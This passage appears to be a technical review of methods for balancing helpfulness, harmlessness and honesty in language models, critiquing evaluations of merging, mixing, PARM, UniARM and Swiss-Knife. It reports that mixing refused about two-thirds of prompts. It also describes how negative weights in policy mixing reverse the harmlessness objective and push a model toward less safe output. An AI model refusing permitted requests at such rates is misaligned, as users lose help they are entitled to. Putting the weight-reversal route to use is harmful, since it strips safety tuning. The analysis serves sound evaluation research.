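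The balanced score in the table is the harmonic mean, or three divided by the sum of 1/quality, 1/safety and 1/honesty. A low score on any of the three sharply lowers the balanced score.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.580 |
| Untouched model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.495 |
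| Best of seven responses | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.471 |
| Merging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.506 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.396 |
| Mixing | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.163 |

Swiss-Knife also outscored the untouched model in 62.7% of direct comparisons, merging in 67.2% and mixing in 88.6%. Mixing was the safest method, but it refused 66.6% of prompts, compared with 29.9% for the untouched model and 27.5% for Swiss-Knife.

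An ordinary average of the three scores ranks the methods in the same order, so the ranking isn't due to the harmonic mean. Merging ranks higher by hypervolume, ahead of both the untouched model and the best of seven responses, because it produces a wider range of outcomes.

On these figures, every method except Swiss-Knife made the model worse on balance, and mixing did far worse than merging. This contradicts the Alpaca-7B tests, where mixing's hypervolume was 29% larger than merging's.

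### Mixing's score is probably an error

With all the weight on one objective, merging and mixing should produce the same output. Merging then uses the parameters of one tuned policy unchanged. Mixing raises that policy's probabilities to the power of one and the others' to the power of zero, which leaves the same policy. The results differ widely:

| All weight on | Merging: quality, safety, honesty | Merging: balanced score | Mixing: quality, safety, honesty | Mixing: balanced score |
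|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.714, 0.910, 0.538 | 0.688 | 0.363, 0.992, 0.432 | 0.494 |
| Honesty | 0.700, 0.940, 0.598 | 0.720 | 0.326, 0.991, 0.404 | 0.458 |
| Harmlessness | 0.408, 0.998, 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.349, 0.993, 0.403 | 0.473 |

The difference between merging and mixing in the first two rows is too large to be due to chance. Their quality scores differ by more than 0.35, while the untouched model's score varied by at most 0.049 across the seven settings.

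The sampling settings don't explain the gap either. The paper's appendix lists a temperature of 1.0 and the same limit on unlikely tokens for both methods. It also lists β = 0.1 for mixing. Under ordinary KL, β cancels out of the mixing rule, so a correct implementation should give the same result with any β. The appendix doesn't describe how the code used this value.

Mixing's scores hardly change with the weights, and they look most like those of the harmlessness policy. One possible cause is that the program ran all three passes with the harmlessness adapter, since mixing three copies of one policy gives that policy back whatever the weights. The match isn't exact, though. Mixing scored 0.06 to 0.08 lower on quality and honesty than merging did with all the weight on harmlessness. Whatever the cause, mixing failed a case with a known answer, so it probably wasn't working as intended, and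 the score of 0.474 shouldn't count as evidence against policy mixing.

### Merging's average hides two different results

Merging's average of 0.708 includes the three settings in the table above where the system doesn't merge anything. Its worst score, 0.543, comes from the harmlessness policy on its own, at a setting where the user has asked for harmlessness alone. The policy's safety score there was 0.998. Even so, Karmakar and colleagues take the 0.543 as a sign that averaging weights gives no protection when one objective dominates the model.

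The balanced score counts quality, safety and honesty equally even when the user doesn't. A method that gives users with one-sided preferences what they asked for can therefore lose to one that ignores the weights. Separating the two kinds of settings gives a fairer picture:

| Method | Average balanced score, one objective only | Average balanced score, two or three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.788 | 0.804 |
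| Untouched model | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Merging | 0.650 | 0.742 |

When merging combined more than one policy, it scored within 0.01 of the untouched model. With equal weights on all three objectives, merging scored 0.763 and the untouched model 0.753. The difference isn't a real lead, because the untouched model's score varied by 0.030 between settings. Merging the three policies mostly removed the damage from tuning for a single objective, but it didn't improve on the model they started from.

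The scores also cast doubt on the tuned policies, and merging cannot produce good trade-offs from policies that haven't learned their own objectives. The helpfulness policy scored no better on quality than the untouched model (0.714 compared with 0.717), and the honesty policy scored worse on honesty (0.598 compared with 0.639).

### Where does Swiss-Knife's lead come from?

The untouched model in the comparison is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but Swiss-Knife's answers come from drafts by a different model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Karmakar and colleagues don't report how this smaller model does by itself, so it may account for much of Swiss-Knife's lead.

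Two other results make this more plausible. Picking the best of seven complete responses did no better than the untouched model, so choosing by reward seems to have helped little when the larger model wrote the text. Swiss-Knife's scores also barely changed with the weights, as one would expect if the drafting model mattered more than the adapters. But when the researchers stopped putting the adapters' scores on a common scale and kept the same drafting model, the balanced score fell by 0.217. This shows that bad selection can do harm, but not how much good selection adds.

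Swiss-Knife also gets more tuning and more computation in this comparison. Karmakar and colleagues tuned their own method but used published defaults for the others. They describe the baselines as matched at seven samples per step, but they list no extra samples in the settings for merging and mixing. At the speeds in the paper, the plain model could write about 11 answers in the time Swiss-Knife takes to write one, and so could a merged model.

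The reported statistical certainty is too high as well. The paper compares 840 pairs of answers and reports a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion that chance alone would produce Swiss-Knife's lead over the untouched model. But the 840 pairs come from 120 prompts, each used seven times with different weights. Neither method's answers change much with the weights, so its seven answers to a prompt are close to repeats. The lead is probably still too large to be chance, but the evidence is closer to that of 120 pairs than 840.

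### Judges that share their origins with the methods

The same research group released both the PKU-SafeRLHF data and the two reward models that score the answers in the Alpaca-7B tests. A method that closely matches this group's idea of harmlessness will score well, even where other people would disagree with that idea.

UniARM's connection to its evaluation is more direct, because Xie and colleagues label its training data with existing reward models, apparently the same ones that score the final results. UniARM could therefore learn those models' errors along with their accurate scores. In the ablations, removing the labels that combine several objectives lowered UniARM's hypervolume from 129.16 to 123.53, still well above PARM's 108.95, so those labels can account for only part of its lead. The labels for single objectives could still have given it an advantage.

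The Swiss-Knife test uses a language model as the judge, which avoids training on the judge's own scores. But the judge belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the drafting model and the base model, and it may favour that family's style. Its helpfulness ratings are also inconsistent. When it rated the same responses twice, these ratings changed by 0.167 on average and had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.98 for harmfulness.

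Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers, so they can't explain Swiss-Knife's lead in helpfulness (0.810 compared with 0.669). A consistent bias would remain, so ratings from people, or from a judge outside the Qwen family, would be a better check.

### Results for other people's methods

Researchers have good reason to get their own method working well and less reason to do the same for its rivals. PARM came first in the paper that introduced it, second in the UniARM paper and last in the CAGE paper. Results for methods that a paper's authors did not invent are therefore the more useful ones:

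| Test | Ranking of other people's methods, best first |
|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | PARM, GenARM, mixing, merging |
| Chen and colleagues | Mixing, GenARM, PARM |
| Karmakar and colleagues | Merging, ARGS, mixing |

The first two rankings disagree on every pair they share, and mixing's rank in the third is probably an error. That leaves the finding that merging trailed the other routes on Alpaca-7B in two tests with almost the same settings. Merging beat ARGS in the third test, but ARGS is much weaker than later guidance methods.

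Even merging's last place may not hold in other tests. Karouzos and Aletras found that merging closely matched retraining on three Qwen models, and Xu and colleagues found that GenARM roughly matched retraining on Alpaca-7B. If both results held generally, merging and GenARM would perform about equally, but merging reached only 70% of GenARM's hypervolume in the test by Lin and colleagues. The very weak KL penalty in that test could explain the gap. A weak penalty lets tuned policies move further apart, and the error from merging grows with the square of the distance between them. Nobody has repeated the test with a stronger penalty when tuning the models to be merged.

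The comparisons that include guidance also use old models. Alpaca, Llama 2 and Tulu 2 date from 2023, and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Alpaca had no preference tuning, so almost any method could improve it considerably. The untouched Qwen2.5 model already scored 0.975 for safety, which left at most 0.025 to gain. Models from late 2026 are far more capable and have had much more preference tuning, so a developer who starts from one should expect smaller gains than the Alpaca tests suggest, and should include the untouched model in any comparison.

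## Does the requested weight produce the requested balance?

In the tests so far, the resulting balance matches the requested weight only loosely. A method can produce excellent trade-offs but at the wrong weights. Hypervolume doesn't measure this mismatch because it doesn't depend on which request led to which outcome.

Xie and colleagues publish an example in which PARM and UniARM guide answers to a question about how to vandalise a classroom. The table shows the harmlessness reward at each weight:

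| Weight on harmlessness | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −34.50 | −44.25 |
| 0.1 | −38.00 | −36.25 |
| 0.2 | −37.75 | −36.00 |
| 0.3 | −32.00 | −34.75 |
| 0.4 | −33.75 | −14.88 |
| 0.5 | −36.25 | −16.00 |
| 0.6 | −5.59 | 6.00 |
| 0.7 | 15.69 | 8.94 |
| 0.8 | 15.69 | 17.00 |
| 0.9 | 15.68 | 17.00 |
| 1.0 | 15.32 | 18.13 |

At every weight up to 0.5, PARM's answer listed ways to do damage. At 0.6 it suggested moving the furniture and hanging up posters. From 0.7 it was a refusal, worded identically at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. UniARM's answers changed more gradually. At 0.4, for instance, the answer advised against vandalism and suggested milder mischief. Xie and colleagues chose the prompt and built UniARM, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

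The common target can itself switch suddenly as the weight changes, so a sudden switch doesn't always mean the method has failed. In the earlier hunting example, the base model can give only a direct answer or a refusal. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the direct answer 7% of the time when helpfulness has a weight of 0.45, and 97% of the time when it has a weight of 0.55. A weight in the common target specifies how much harmlessness the user would give up for a point of helpfulness, but it doesn't guarantee a particular mixture of the two.

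### Why reward scale matters

The weights on two rewards mean little if the rewards have arbitrary scales. Suppose annotators agree 95% of the time about which of two replies is safer, but only 73% of the time about which is more helpful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two replies' fitted rewards differ by about three points for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Equal weights then give harmlessness about three times the influence because annotators agreed more about it, even if the user cares equally about both.

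Karmakar and colleagues prove that, in systems that choose among drafts, an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the spread (standard deviation) of its scores. An objective that scores every draft almost the same can hardly affect the choice, whatever its weight.

Swiss-Knife measured these spreads within a typical set of seven drafts and found 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, a ratio of about 6.4 to 4.5 to 1. It calculates that a user who gave each objective a third of the weight would actually give harmlessness 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. Equal influence would require putting more than 70% of the weight on honesty.

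Swiss-Knife corrects this by normalising each objective's scores within every set of drafts:

normalised score = (score − average of the set) / spread of the set

With normalisation, multiplying all of an adapter's scores by ten or adding a constant to them has no effect. Karmakar and colleagues also prove that normalisation keeps the same trade-offs reachable and changes only which weights lead to them.

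The formula can magnify noise. If someone asks how to pitch a tent, all seven drafts are about equally harmless, and the small differences between their harmlessness scores are mostly noise. Dividing by the spread enlarges those differences until harmlessness counts as much as it would for a dangerous question. A fixed scale for each objective, measured once on a varied set of prompts, would avoid this.

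GenARM's developers set the scale by hand. In their test of helpfulness against harmlessness, they chose the exponents on the two reward models so that

helpfulness exponent + 0.2 × harmlessness exponent = 1

Halfway along this range, the exponents are 0.5 and 2.5, so harmlessness gets five times its nominal weight. They also trained the two reward models with different values of β_r, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Lin and colleagues later ran GenARM with 0.01 for both and with plain weights that sum to one. This treated the objectives alike, but dropping the hand-set correction may have made GenARM's output follow the weights less closely.

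### Swiss-Knife with and without normalisation

To test normalisation, Karmakar and colleagues repeated their experiment without it on 60 prompts at seven settings of the weights. The balanced score fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety did not change measurably. We would expect this order from the spreads, since honesty had the least influence and harmlessness the most.

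However, unequal spreads may account for only part of the damage. To make its final choice, Swiss-Knife adds each draft's tournament rating to its weighted reward. The two terms are about the same size with normalisation, but without it the tournament term was typically 524 times as large, so the user's weights had almost no direct effect on the final choice. They probably had little effect inside the tournament either, because half of each match depends on the drafting model's own probabilities, and the rewards differed by only a few thousandths. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not separate these two effects of normalisation.

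Normalisation was also not enough to make the weights work well. The correlation between the requested weights and the scores achieved was 0.21 with normalisation, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.01 without it. These are Swiss-Knife's scores with normalisation:

| Weights: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Quality | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.799 | 0.651 | 0.955 |
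| 0, 1, 0 | 0.787 | 0.649 | 0.965 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.799 | 0.680 | 0.973 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.962 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.787 | 0.694 | 0.968 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.807 | 0.694 | 0.965 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.960 |

The honesty score was lowest when honesty had all the weight, and it tied for highest in a setting that gave honesty no weight. Quality was the same whether all the weight was on helpfulness or on harmlessness. Only safety roughly followed its weight, and its score varied by just 0.018 in total. The balanced score varied by 0.028 over the seven settings, slightly less than the 0.030 for the untouched model, which does not use the weights.

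Karmakar and colleagues conclude that the weights adjust the output within a small region, and they call for a test with more settings. The region may be small partly because a user's weights only affect which of seven drafts is selected, and those drafts, all from the same small model, may have a similar balance.

### Mean inner product in the Alpaca tests

The mean inner product (MIP) does take account of which weights led to which outcome. It comes from the same tests on Alpaca-7B as the hypervolumes:

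| Method | MIP, Lin and colleagues | MIP, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Mixing | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | 3.58 |

GenARM had the second-highest hypervolume in the first test but the lowest MIP. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the separate training of its reward models. The jointly trained reward models also came first with three objectives. PARM scored 1.42 when guiding Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 0.93 for GenARM and 0.92 for MOD-w2s. On Tulu 2 13B, UniARM scored 1.34, PARM 1.21 and GenARM 1.07.

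But GenARM's MIP more than doubled between the two papers, while its hypervolume changed by less than 2%. The other three methods' MIP rose by only 0.16 to 0.21. The second test cut answers off at 512 tokens instead of 1,024, which might explain a small rise for every method but hardly explains a rise of 0.98 for one. With the larger Alpaca-65B as the base model, GenARM scored 1.81 in one paper and 1.99 in the other, a difference similar to the other methods' gains. The 0.80 therefore looks like the outlier, and GenARM probably follows the requested weights about as well as merging does, or slightly better. Mixing beat both in each paper.

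UniARM's lead over PARM comes partly from the training labels that combine the objectives. Without those labels, UniARM's MIP fell from 3.58 to 3.23, a loss of about two-fifths of the lead.

### What the mean inner product leaves out

MIP depends on the units of the rewards. Lin and colleagues describe PARM's 2.59 as a 223.8% improvement on GenARM's 0.80. Any percentage lead in reward depends on where the scale starts, and this one would be 17% if both reward models added 10 points to every answer. That shift would not change the ranking of the methods, but stretching one reward's scale could. In the classroom example, harmlessness rewards range from about −44 to 18 and helpfulness rewards only from about −6 to 14, so harmlessness has much more effect on the total.

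MIP also mixes two different qualities. For weights w_i and rewards q_i, it equals

Σ average(w_i) · average(q_i) + Σ covariance(w_i, q_i)

The first sum measures how good the answers are overall. The second measures how strongly each reward rises with its weight. For the published classroom scores, the two parts are:

| | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | −6.54 | −3.50 |
| Response to the weights | 8.34 | 8.41 |
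| MIP | 1.80 | 4.90 |

Nearly all of UniARM's lead on this prompt comes from higher average rewards. Both methods responded to the weights about equally, although PARM's answers changed abruptly and UniARM's more gradually. This split may not hold for the averages over 1,500 prompts, but the same calculation on the full results would show how much of each method's MIP comes from its response to the weights.

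### Choosing the merging coefficients

With merging, a developer also has to convert the user's weights w into merging coefficients λ. The best λ can differ from w when one reward falls more steeply than another. Rame and colleagues prove that if the merged models cover the whole Pareto front, then for each weighted sum of the rewards, some λ is best, but the proof doesn't identify it. Shi and colleagues call the relation between w and λ intricate and warn that setting λ = w can give worse results.

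Trying a range of coefficients on validation prompts, as in Rame and colleagues' procedure, can settle the matter. Here is an example with invented rewards:

| λ for the harmlessness policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.70 | 3.12 |
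| 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.10 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 | 1.60 |

A user with equal weights should get a λ of 0.75, and a user who puts 0.2 on harmlessness should get 0.25. Once the developer has measured the two reward columns, they need only arithmetic to find λ for another user.

The same kind of table can calibrate the weights in policy mixing or the exponents in guidance. The table doesn't solve the problem of units, because doubling every harmlessness reward would change which row is selected. A developer could avoid this by letting users compare sample answers from each row and pick the one they like instead of asking them for a weight.

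### Weights outside the range from zero to one

Weights can sum to one even if one is negative and another is greater than one. When Shi and colleagues gave a harmlessness policy a negative weight, mixing the models still produced coherent text, while merging their parameters produced repeated words.

With mixing, a negative weight reverses the objective. The system divides by the harmlessness policy's probabilities instead of multiplying by them, so it favours the tokens that this policy makes less likely. As the weight on harmlessness went from 0 to −4, the harmlessness reward fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88. Shi and colleagues point out that this effect doesn't require tuning an unsafe model, because tuning for a reward also captures what would lower it.

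An operator who offers adjustable weights should therefore reject negative ones on the server, because users can bypass a limit set only in the app. Merging coefficients are separate from these weights, and Bone Soups can use slightly negative coefficients even when all of a user's weights are within the normal range.

### What a sound test of control would measure

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes measuring control separately for each objective, as the rank correlation between its weight and the reward achieved. Kendall's coefficient is one suitable measure. It compares every pair of settings and equals 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher reward, −1 if it always brings a lower one, and about 0 if there is no pattern. Stretching a reward's scale or adding a constant does not change the coefficient.

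For harmlessness in the classroom example, the coefficient is about 0.6 for PARM and 0.95 for UniARM, a difference that did not show up in the covariance. Across Swiss-Knife's seven settings, the coefficient is 0.65 for safety, 0.06 for quality and 0 for honesty.

Even an ideal policy can score badly on this measure if two objectives favor the same reply. Suppose reply X beats reply Y by one point on the first objective and by two on the second, the base model writes each half the time, and β = 1. The ideal policy writes X 88% of the time with all the weight on the second objective but only 73% of the time with all the weight on the first, so the first objective's reward falls as its weight rises. Putting the rewards on a common scale would remove the effect in this example.

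*One Model for All* (2026) trains a model to make its rewards match the preference vector, using the squared difference between them as the error. Each weight is therefore a target for the corresponding reward. The error would be a poor test by itself, because it also penalizes rewards above the target. If a user asks for 0.5 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, rewards of 0.8 and 0.8 would be better for them than 0.5 and 0.5, but would produce a larger error.

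A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a test should also report the range of each reward and the largest change from a single step in the weight. It should compare the range with the variation of an untouched model, as Karmakar and colleagues do for the balanced score. In the classroom example, one step of 0.1 accounted for 57% of PARM's range in harmlessness and 35% of UniARM's, compared with 10% for an even response.

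Researchers would have to calculate these figures for each prompt separately, with several answers at each setting to reduce chance variation. Averages over prompts can hide sudden switches. If half of all prompts switched from a full answer to a refusal at a harmlessness weight of 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, the average would change more gradually than the answers to any one prompt. A user of the outdoor-sports app who asked about hunting would still get either the full list of animals or a refusal.
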